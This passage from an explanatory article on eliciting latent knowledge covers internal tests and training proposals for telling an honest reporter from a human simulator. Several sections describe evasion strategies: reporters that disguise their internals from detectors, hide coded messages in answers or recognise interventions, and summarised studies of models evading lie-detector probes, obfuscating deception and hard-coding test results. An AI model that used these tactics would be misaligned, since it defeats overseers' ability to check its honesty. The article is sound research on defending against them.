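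Some contest entries proposed rewarding reporters whose answers differ between worlds with identical footage. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the worlds the human considers possible. Its answers would vary, but they wouldn't depend on whether the diamond is there. Testers who know the truth could detect this, because over many examples its answer would be yes about as often when the diamond is gone as when it is there.

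Testers can stage only the kinds of tampering they understand. A reporter might simulate a well-informed tester instead of an ordinary viewer. It would then answer correctly in all four cases but still be wrong when a more sophisticated plan fools the testers too.

### Changing the fact or the belief inside the predictor

An internal test looks at what the reporter's answer depends on. It can start from an ordinary case, in which the diamond is there and everyone knows it. The test would have three steps:

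1. Find the part of the predictor's activations that holds the fact. Copying this part from a run in which the diamond is gone should change, for example, the forecast of what a repaired camera would show.
2. Find the part that holds the human's belief. Copying it from a run in which the human thinks the diamond is gone should change the forecast of whether the human raises the alarm.
3. Change only the fact, then only the belief, then both, and record the reporter's answer each time.

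Let a(F, B) be the probability that the reporter gives to "yes". F is the fact held in the activations and B is the belief, with 1 for "present" and 0 for "gone". Two scores then summarise the result:

fact score = [a(1, 1) − a(0, 1)] / [a(1, 1) − a(0, 0)]

belief score = [a(1, 1) − a(1, 0)] / [a(1, 1) − a(0, 0)]

Here are invented results for four reporters:

| Reporter | No change | Fact changed | Belief changed | Both changed | Fact score | Belief score |
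|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Human simulator | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed reporter | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut reporter | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The shortcut reporter from the careful robber example answers "safe" if either the diamond is safe or the human will believe it is. Changing either record alone does not affect its answer, so testers who never changed both at once might conclude that it used neither.

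The mixed reporter could get its scores by giving some weight to both records in every scenario, or by following the belief completely in 60% of scenarios and the fact in the rest. If it follows the belief in the most complicated scenarios, it will probably fail on the questions that matter most, even though its average looks moderate. Testers would therefore need to examine each scenario's score, from the simplest scenario to the most complicated.

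The human's belief normally depends on the fact, because a visible theft changes the footage and the footage changes what the human thinks. Testers would have to hold the belief fixed while changing the fact. Prakash and colleagues did something similar when they froze the activations at the drink tokens while swapping the characters' ordering IDs.

A score of zero also means little unless the change altered the belief as intended. If the forecast of what the human will do stays the same, the testers have probably changed the wrong thing. They should also change random parts of the activations to see how far merely disturbing the network moves the answer.

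If the predictor stores beliefs and facts in a shared value slot, changing the slot's contents everywhere would change both records. The testers would have to change the value only where it records the human's belief, or remove the belief router, and see whether the reporter's answer changes. Steele and colleagues made both kinds of change, but only to study how a model answers questions about stories, and they did not train a separate reporter.

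Abram Demski's entry in the ELK contest also used causal changes, but it used the reporter's answers to find them. Someone picks a question and a different answer, such as "no" to the question about the diamond. A search then finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer. The predictor recomputes everything downstream, and the reporter answers other questions about the result. The internal test locates the fact and the belief without using the reporter, so a bad reporter can't influence where the testers look.

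### Propositional probes

To find the human's belief, testers need to read both what the predictor represents and whom it concerns. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a method for reading such pairings from activations. In its tests, each text gave two people's countries, jobs and favourite foods, and the probes had to recover all six propositions, such as "Greg is a nurse".

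One set of probes recognises names, countries, jobs and foods at individual words. Another measurement then decides which name each attribute belongs to. For activations z and w at two words, it computes

similarity = zᵀ U S² Uᵀ w

where U contains the 50 most important directions for binding and S contains their strengths. The method assigns each attribute to the name with the highest similarity.

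To find those directions, the researchers first moved the two people's binding tags to their midpoint, so the model could only guess which attribute belonged to whom. They then calculated which small changes to a name and an attribute, made together, would restore the right answers. This calculation used the model's sensitivity to changes in many directions, so it wasn't limited to the tags in the training texts.

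Feng and colleagues tested the probes on Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. They trained the probes on simple English templates and also tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. The table gives the average overlap between the extracted and correct propositions, calculated as the number in both lists divided by the number in either.

| Text and condition | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
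|---|---|---|
| English templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| English templates, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| English stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| English stories, with the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Spanish stories, with the same instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, after training the model to answer them wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

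The probes kept most of their accuracy while the model's answers became unreliable. But after the model had learned to answer Spanish questions wrongly, the probes recovered all six propositions in only 9% of texts, down from 26%.

The probes also inherited some of the model's gender bias. When a text described a person whose gender didn't fit the stereotype for their job, the probes became less accurate, but much less so than the model's answers. Feng and colleagues infer that bias affects both the model's internal record and how the model uses it. A probe reads the record as it is, so it can get around only the second effect.

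These tests don't separate a direct translator from a human simulator. The texts state every fact plainly, so an ordinary reader would believe all the correct propositions, and a probe that recorded that reader's beliefs would do just as well as one that recorded the facts. The tests do show that a probe can recover something other than what the model is about to say, as did the experiments on models that make mistakes for Bob.

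To help with the internal test, the method would have to read longer propositions, such as "the guard believes that the diamond is on the pedestal", and distinguish them from claims about the diamond itself. It would also have to handle more people, because a vault scenario might involve a robber, a guard and an evaluator. When a text contained three names, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third.

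### Activation oracles are reporters too

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained them for four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each question contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the activations being examined at those positions near the start of the oracle's computation:

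new state = old state + (length of old state) × v / (length of v)

Here v is one of the examined activations. Rescaling it keeps a large activation from swamping the oracle and a small one from disappearing.

The training set had about a million examples. They included questions about the hidden instructions given to a chatbot, requests for the words before or after a passage, and yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?" The researchers then tested the oracles on models that withheld information. In one game, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that also used the model's internals.

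An activation oracle is a reporter in the ELK sense because it uses a predictor's internal state to answer questions. People know the answers to its training questions about truth, so, like other ELK reporters, it could fit the labels by learning to report either what the predictor represents as true or what people would say is true.

The secret-word result is some evidence against pure human simulation, because the prompts and replies did not reveal the word and a person who read them would not have known it. But that person would have been uncertain rather than confidently wrong, so the experiment doesn't show what an oracle reports when the examined model represents both the truth and a human's confident mistake.

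An oracle might also work out an answer by itself, by reconstructing the original text from the activations and judging it with its own knowledge. Researchers call this problem text inversion. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the human simulator's underlying problem is that it reasons by itself instead of consulting the predictor, and that other reporters could do the same. Such a reporter may do well on questions people can answer, but it won't gain access to the predictor's greater knowledge.

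Karvonen and colleagues tested for text inversion by training models on the lives of 100 invented people. They then gave the oracle these models' activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The text offered no clue to the person's favourite food or sport, and the oracle had never seen activations from the newly trained model. It answered about 14% of questions correctly for the open models, compared with about 5% without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered 35% correctly. So oracles can read something beyond the text, but they often guess wrong, and nobody trained them to express uncertainty.

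Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle doesn't reveal how it reached its answer. The internal test could provide part of that explanation. Because an oracle takes activations as input, testers could change how those activations represent the fact or the viewer's belief, then ask whether the diamond is there and what someone watching the camera would think. Changing the belief should affect a direct translator's answer only to the second question, but a human simulator's answers to both.

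### When nobody names the evaluator

The predictor may have nothing to attach the evaluator's belief to. In the story experiments, the ordering IDs belonged to characters in the text, but the evaluator usually isn't part of the predictor's input. In one of Prakash and colleagues' tests, the question was about a character who did not appear in the story, and the model answered "unknown", following the instructions in the prompt. Copying in activations from a story that included the character changed the answer to a drink.

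Testers could add a sentence to the predictor's input about an evaluator who is watching the footage. The predictor would then have someone to track, and testers could look for its representation of that person's belief. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* already describes the evaluator in the prompt, though for a different purpose.

The added sentence might create the record the testers are looking for, so finding that record would not show that the reporter normally uses it. To check, the testers could locate the record with the sentence present, then remove the sentence and see whether changing the same part of the activations still affects the reporter's answer.

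A second approach is to look for an internal state that predicts the evaluator's actual answers, which trainers already have, including hesitant answers to ambiguous footage. This approach doesn't depend on names, and it would also suit evaluators that aren't people. If a set of automatic checks grades a program, for example, trainers could look for a state that predicts whether the program passes, without treating the checks as a character with beliefs.

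### A reporter with its own model of the human

The human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe does the human's inference itself, so its answer would stay the same if testers changed the predictor's record of the human's belief, changed the fact while holding the footage fixed, or did both. Each score would then be zero divided by zero, and the test could not classify this reporter.

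The remedy is to add another change, which alters the predictor's forecast of what the camera shows but keeps the diamond's location fixed. A direct translator should give the same answer as before, because it reads the diamond's location and not the footage. A simulator that does its own inference would change its answer.

A complete test would change the fact, the belief and the footage, separately and together. Changing only the footage is not enough, because the shortcut reporter never uses the finished video. If only the footage affected the answer, researchers would have to look for a representation of the human's belief inside the reporter.

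### Subspaces that work for the wrong reason

A flexible search for subspaces can badly mislead researchers. Swap tests match the steps of a proposed algorithm to parts of a network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any function to make the match, however complicated. They could therefore "find" the human's belief in a network that never computes it.

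Most researchers allow only linear matches, which rules out the most extreme cases but could also make the search miss a belief that the network stores in a more complicated form. Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of the method doesn't require linear matches. If researchers drop that restriction, they have no principled way to decide how complicated a match may be.

Linear searches can also overfit. Feng and colleagues tried distributed alignment search, the method that Steele and colleagues later used, on texts about two people. The subspace it found could swap the first two people's attributes, but in texts with a third person it could not swap the second and third. When they used this subspace in the propositional probes, the share of template texts with all six propositions correct fell from 97% to zero.

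Steele and colleagues respond by looking for results that a mere fit wouldn't produce, such as the selective damage from removing a router. The same approach would work for reporters. Testers could fit the belief subspace to forecasts of a guard's actions, then see whether it also affects forecasts of what the guard will say. They would use it on the reporter only after that, so the subspace couldn't have been fitted to the reporter's answers.

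These precautions make a high belief score more convincing than a low one. If changing the belief reliably changes the reporter's answer about the diamond, the reporter probably uses that belief. A low score could mean that the reporter doesn't use the belief, or that the testers found only part of it.

### When belief and fact always agree

If the human is right in every example, analyzing those examples cannot show which internal state holds the fact and which holds the belief. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls the same problem in truth probes "perfect aliasing", meaning that two signals are indistinguishable because they always have the same value. The paper therefore also trains a probe on a mixture that includes deceptive contexts, where the answer the model is supposed to give is the opposite of the truth.

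The internal test requires cases where the fact and the human's belief differ, and these must appear in the predictor's training data but not in the reporter's. Stories and recordings of people being fooled contain many such cases. To predict that a deceived guard will walk calmly past an empty pedestal, the predictor has to use both the theft and the guard's mistake. Testers could use examples like this to find the predictor's separate records of the fact and the belief, then study a reporter trained only on cases where the human was right.

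There is also a theoretical reason to expect separate records. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies small transformers that predict two artificial processes, each with a hidden state and each responding to the other's signals. It proves that an ideal observer who sees all the signals can track the two hidden states separately if they start out unrelated. Separate records also need fewer dimensions. If each hidden state has three possible values and one of the processes has three possible signals, a joint record needs up to 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 dimensions, while separate records need at most 3 + 9 − 2 = 10.

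The transformers learned separate records. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the network's estimate of one process's state, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct predictions for the new estimate. Some pairs of processes did not allow such clean changes, and giving the network only a simplified summary of the signals could break the separation.

By analogy, the vault and its evaluator are two processes connected by the footage. A predictor that models the footage exactly could track them separately, but one that models it only roughly might mix them up. The analogy is limited because the network's records were estimates of each process's state, and neither process had a belief about the other.

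Sturgeon and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for truth and for what a historical character would endorse, which is also somewhat encouraging. But people in the nineteenth century disagreed with modern science about many things, whereas a modern evaluator and the model may disagree only in rare cases of tampering.

If the predictor's representations of its own beliefs and the human's beliefs never differ, it has no information about the diamond that the human lacks, so there is no latent knowledge to elicit. The difficult case is a predictor in which they differ only for sophisticated plans that no tester has examined.

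### When no single place holds the fact

The test assumes that the predictor has a record of the diamond's location that testers can change. If the predictor's ontology differs severely from a human's, that record might be a complicated function of millions of activations, and changing it would require the translation that nobody knows how to write.

Even familiar facts can be hard to locate inside a model. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts in which objects move among seven boxes. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B found no consistent record of every box's contents at the last word of the text. The model may compute a box's contents only when a question requires it, much as it does with a lookback. If so, testers would have to intervene after asking the question.

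Testers could also copy much larger parts of the activations. Suppose two runs of the vault produce the same footage, but a thief takes the diamond in only one of them. Testers could copy everything the predictor computed about the room from one run into the other, while keeping the forecast of the footage and of the human's reactions. This would change whether the predictor represents the diamond as stolen, without requiring testers to isolate that representation. But other details, such as the thief's route, would change too. Testers could partly control for this by also using pairs of runs in which a thief takes the same route but leaves the diamond.

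The belief half of the test may still work when the fact half doesn't, if the predictor represents the human's thoughts in familiar concepts but the room in unfamiliar ones. A high belief score would then be a reason to suspect that the reporter is relaying the human's beliefs. A low score wouldn't show that it translates the facts correctly, because it might be using neither record, or translating the facts badly.

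### Checking the test itself

Testers can trust their scores only if the scores predict how a reporter behaves when the human is wrong. To check this, they need cases where somebody knows the truth. Friedl and colleagues call for experiments on models with hidden knowledge, where the researchers know the answer but the model doesn't reveal it. A simulated vault could provide such cases. The software would record where the diamond is, and a separate group of people would judge the footage without seeing that record.

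Researchers could first train one reporter on the true answers in all four versions of the vault and another on the viewers' answers. These would serve as a known translator and a known simulator, at least within the simulation. If the internal test couldn't distinguish them, it wouldn't be worth using on other reporters.

Researchers could then train many reporters only on cases where the camera works, measure each one's fact and belief scores, and only afterwards ask them about tampered cameras. The scores would pass the test if reporters with high belief scores usually repeated the viewers' mistakes and those with high fact scores usually didn't. This result would be much better evidence than scores that look reasonable on the training cases.

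Success with one kind of tampering might not carry over to another. Ying and colleagues found that probes for ordinary truths barely detected sycophantic lies. A probe trained on cases where the user expected false statements did even worse on ordinary truths, scoring about 0.28, which means it mostly ranked false statements above true ones. Testers could guard against this by holding back whole kinds of tampering, such as fake diamonds or altered recordings, until the final check.

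Testers could also use questions that nobody can answer today but that will have known answers later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Testers could record a reporter's answers and its internal scores now, then compare them with the truth once someone opens the vault. But this test would leave out any theft that nobody ever discovers.

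## Can a reporter be kept from using the model of the human?

Developers can make it harder for a reporter to use a model of the human, but no known method guarantees that it won't. Many of the ideas come from a contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran in early 2022, which drew 197 proposals. ARC answered each family of proposals with a counterexample, a conceivable predictor for which the method would still favour a bad reporter. ARC gave prizes to proposals that survived the counterexamples it had already listed, and honorable mentions to some others.

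### Mind-blindness

A human simulator has to reason much like a person, so its activations should help to predict what people do. Several entries proposed training a second network to make such predictions from the reporter's activations, and penalizing the reporter when that network succeeds. The second network must predict something other than the labelled answers, because a good reporter matches those too. ARC suggests using people's answers to questions they are unsure about, which the training data leaves out, or their estimates of their own uncertainty.

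Calvin McCarter's 2022 entry, which received an honorable mention, calls its version "mind-blindness". Trainers first build a human simulator on purpose. It receives the predictor's state and a question about what a person believes, and learns to predict how a human labeller would explain an answer. A detector network then tries to work out this simulator's activations from the reporter's. The two networks have opposing goals:

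reporter loss = error on the labelled questions − α × detector loss

detector loss = error in predicting the simulator's activations + γ × (sum of the detector's squared weights)

The detector is trained to minimize its loss, while the reporter's objective improves as that loss grows. If the reporter contains a copy of the simulator, the detector only has to copy the matching activations, perhaps in a different order. The γ term discourages the detector from becoming complex enough to model the human by itself.

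McCarter targets activations because a reporter could easily output bad predictions of people's explanations even if it were able to make good ones, but running a simulation without leaving any trace in its activations would be harder. The method needs labels that force the simulator to learn how people reason about the video, not just what the video shows. The detector might also need about as many weights as either of the other networks.

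The penalty could also punish a direct translator, because the human is right in the easy training cases. If a translator's activations record that the diamond is on the pedestal, they also help the detector predict a simulator that has reached the same conclusion. Adding questions that people are unsure about would weaken this connection, but trainers would need cases where people are wrong to separate the translator from the simulator properly.

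### The obfuscated human simulator

ARC's counterexample to these penalties is a human simulator whose model of the human is in a form that the detector does not recognize. For example, the reporter might scramble its intermediate results and unscramble only the final answer. Access to the scrambled results would not help the detector if unscrambling them were harder than learning to predict people from scratch.

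In the extreme case, the disguise could use a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, which ARC describes as widely considered possible. Nobody could then adapt the reporter to another task or do much else with it except run it. ARC thinks much simpler disguises would defeat the proposals it received.

A penalty can still help, because disguising a human simulator makes it longer. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a human simulator needs 1,000 bits if it reuses the predictor's model of people. Suppose also that a disguise good enough to avoid the penalty adds 50,000 bits, and that training finds whichever reporter is shorter.

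| Cost of translation | Winner without the penalty | Winner with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bits | human simulator (1,000 bits) | direct translator (10,000 bits) |
| 10,000,000 bits | human simulator (1,000 bits) | disguised human simulator (51,000 bits) |

ARC's counterexample concerns the bottom row, where translation is so hard that a simulator is simpler even with its disguise. In the top row, the penalty works because the disguise adds more complexity than translation does. Judging from these invented numbers, penalties could be most useful when translation is only moderately difficult.

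The counterexample shows that a disguised simulator could satisfy the training objective in the worst case, not how often ordinary training would produce one. Training doesn't particularly favor a disguised simulator unless there is a penalty that the disguise helps it avoid. The possibility of disguise also limits what a penalty can do about the impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues, which assumes that training favors neither an honest reporter nor one that simulates its evaluator. A penalty removes that assumption only if it can distinguish the two reporters, which a good enough disguise prevents.

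### Training against internal probes

The closest experiments concern lying rather than human simulation. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a probe to flag lies when labelling training data. When training let models try out their own responses, some learned to lie in ways the probe missed, with deception rates above 85%. Models became honest instead if the probe caught enough lies, or if training kept them close enough to the original model. Training only on a fixed set of responses kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

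The probe read the original model's activations, not those of the model being trained, so the models that evaded it did so by changing what they wrote rather than by disguising their own internal states.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* studied a coding task in which models can cheat by writing the expected test results into their programs. The cheating arose naturally from the task, whereas earlier work had rewarded harmful output directly. When trained against a deception detector, some models remained honest, while others became deceptive and obfuscated the deception.

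Training that makes a model dishonest doesn't necessarily hide what it knows. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) rewarded models for some verdicts that an automatic checker could not verify. In one setting, this training taught a model to bluff, but a linear probe fitted before the training could still read the truth. This is only one result, but it fits the idea that models are less likely to hide information when nothing penalizes them for holding it.

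### Compressing the predictor's state

Developers could limit the information the reporter receives instead of penalizing the reporter. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer won a prize for a proposal to compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it. ARC describes a version in which a compressor turns the state into a shorter record, Z, with enough information to answer a chosen set of questions. Another network tries to reconstruct the camera footage from Z, and training penalizes the compressor if that network succeeds. Ideally, Z would contain the diamond's location but not enough about the footage to show what a viewer would conclude.

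The counterexample moves the human simulator into the compressor. The compressor works out how a human who saw the footage would answer the chosen questions, then stores those answers in as few bits as possible. This record keeps the human's mistakes but loses most details of the footage, so the reconstruction fails. It can be shorter than any record useful for direct translation because it omits whatever means nothing to the human.

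ARC was less sure of this counterexample than of some others. The simplest version would have to list every possible world, which is impractical, and ARC acknowledged that compression does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder. It expected the best compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate humans in others. Such a mixture would still be dangerous if the imitation occurred mostly in cases of sophisticated tampering.

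### Erasing the human's belief

Concept erasure, a more direct approach, tries to change a model's activations so that nobody can recover a chosen property from them, such as the gender of the person a text describes. In ELK, it would remove the human's belief from the predictor's activations before the reporter reads them. Perfect erasure would stop even a simulator with its own model of the human, because the activations would no longer contain the information needed to calculate that belief.

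Linear erasure protects only against linear probes, whereas a reporter may be a large neural network. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested earlier erasure methods against nonlinear classifiers. In their main comparisons, the best of those methods still left the classifiers 8 to 14 percentage points above chance at identifying gender or race. Their method, Obliviator, removed nearly all of this information, though it often somewhat reduced performance on other tasks.

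Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, erased a concept while losing less of the other information. They train one network to encode the activations without the unwanted concept, and another to reconstruct the original activations from that encoding plus the concept's value. The reconstruction encourages the encoder to keep everything else. After they erased gender from BERT's activations on short biographies, a classifier could identify gender only about as well as chance, but could still pick the right profession out of 28 about 74% of the time. With Obliviator, profession accuracy was 56% to 61% at a similar level of erasure.

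Gender and profession are only partly related, but a human's beliefs about the vault usually match the facts. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves a bound that shows why this matters. Let X be the original activations, A the concept to erase, and Z the result. If Z contains no information about A, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

Here I(Z; X) is the information that Z retains about X, and H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who already knows A. The same reasoning applies if we replace X with the truth about the diamond, T, and let A be the human's belief:

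I(Z; T) ≤ H(T | A)

Suppose the human says "yes" to half the questions and is right 95% of the time, whichever answer they give. The truth about each question carries one bit of information, and erasure leaves at most 0.29 bits of it. Because erasure removes any information about the truth that would help predict the human's belief, a reporter that reads only Z could answer at most 55% of the questions correctly, while a human simulator would get 95% right. If the human were always right, erasure would leave no information about the diamond.

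In experiments by Akbari and colleagues, erasure similarly did more damage when the unwanted attribute was more closely related to the property they wanted to keep. Simai and colleagues note that their guarantees require the attribute and the property to be independent, although small departures from independence did little harm in a simulation.

Trainers could avoid this limit by fitting the erasure method to equal numbers of all four versions of the vault, so that the human's belief doesn't predict the fact. But they can stage only tampering they understand, and a method fitted to those cases might miss the belief in others. On ordinary footage, the method would also have to preserve information about the facts, even though the facts predict what the human believes. It should remove only the information about the belief that the facts don't already provide, and trainers can't check this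 without knowing the facts.

Erasure might still do little damage to a predictor that keeps facts and beliefs well separated. Akbari and colleagues found that it generally did less damage to more capable models, and caused only mild losses in one model when they used labels for the information they wanted to keep. If the predictor instead stores both in a shared value slot, erasing "on the pedestal" from that slot would remove the diamond's real location as well as the guard's belief, whereas removing the belief router might leave the location readable.

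### What a mind-blind reporter could not say

A reporter without any information about belief could not answer many useful questions, such as whether the guard has noticed the theft, whether the robber expects to escape, or whether a plan will mislead the people who approve it. Developers could erase only the information about the evaluator's beliefs, but the predictor might use the same machinery to represent the guard's. They could also train one reporter for facts and another for beliefs, though a question such as "Did the robber trick the guard?" involves both.

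Even answers about physical objects depend on human concepts. To say that a diamond is "safe", a reporter has to know which situations people would describe that way. Hubinger suggested that a model of people might give the translator a dictionary. A penalty that removed this dictionary along with the human's mistakes could make direct translation harder to learn. A better penalty would target the use of a particular person's conclusion about the vault and spare general knowledge of human language, but the proposals don't explain how to separate the two.

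### Rewarding answers that depend on the hidden facts

Developers could instead reward the translator's advantages. One proposal is to reward reporters whose answers differ between worlds with identical footage, but a reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed to vary its answers.

To rule out random answers, some entries required the answers to be useful to another AI. In the most common version, a second network uses the answers to guess the predictor's activations, and the reporter gets more reward when the guesses improve. If the second network has limited computing power, it may not be able to extract much information from random answers.

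ARC replied that the reporter could hide messages in its answers by varying its phrasing, or by using an arbitrary code when answering questions that people can't check. Trainers might allow only a few possible answers and require them to be consistent. But the reporter could still hide information in its answers about details that the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. When the camera may have been tampered with, the footage also leaves open whether the camera is working, so the reporter might choose its answer to that question to carry a message instead of the truth.

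Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal that compares a reporter's answers across slightly different scenarios. Suppose a robber takes one second to raise a fake screen in front of the camera, half a second in the next scenario, and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames. A human simulator reports that the diamond is gone as long as the screen's movement is visible, then abruptly switches to reporting that it is safe once the movement falls between frames. A direct translator's answer stays nearly the same throughout. Training could therefore penalize reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's activations barely change.

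However, a small change in activations might represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting "not" could reverse a fact while barely changing the activations. The translator would then incur the penalty for reporting the difference.

### Interventions that the reporter defines

Demski's entry was a training method that searches for the smallest change to the predictor's state that flips one of the reporter's answers. After the change, a person judges whether the reporter's answers to further questions make sense together.

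A direct translator should do well because changing its answer requires changing the diamond's location, which then affects later steps of the predictor's computation. A human simulator reads the predicted footage, which comes too late in the computation to have the same effects.

ARC's main counterexample is a reporter that recognizes when someone has changed the predictor's state. It monitors a small part of the activations, which ARC calls the "signal". If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human watching the footage. If someone has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a human answering under that assumption.

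The search would alter the signal, because that takes a smaller change than moving the diamond in the predictor's model of the vault. The reporter's answers would then look plausible because they would come from a simulated human reasoning about an imagined theft. Like the disguised simulator, this reporter is a worst case, and ARC does not estimate how likely training would be to find it.

Testing with interventions found independently of the reporter would avoid this particular trick. But trainers would first have to locate the fact in the predictor, which would be difficult if the predictor stored the same fact in different places each time.

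### Improving the simulated human

Some entries accepted that the reporter would simulate a human and tried to improve the human it simulated. Let H(n) be an evaluator who becomes more careful as n increases. Trainers would use judgments from H(1) up to H(N), hoping the reporter would extend the trend to the truth. ARC objected that the reporter might learn to imitate some later evaluator, H(M), who still misses certain kinds of tampering.

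Labelling each judgment with its value of n would discourage the reporter from imitating only one evaluator. But the reporter might learn which kinds of people made the judgments at each value of n. If trainers then asked for a judgment at a value that no real evaluator could reach, the reporter might treat the request as an error.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* later tested a similar approach with some success. But its sycophancy experiment used one-digit sums that people can check, so it leaves ARC's objection about undetected tampering unresolved.
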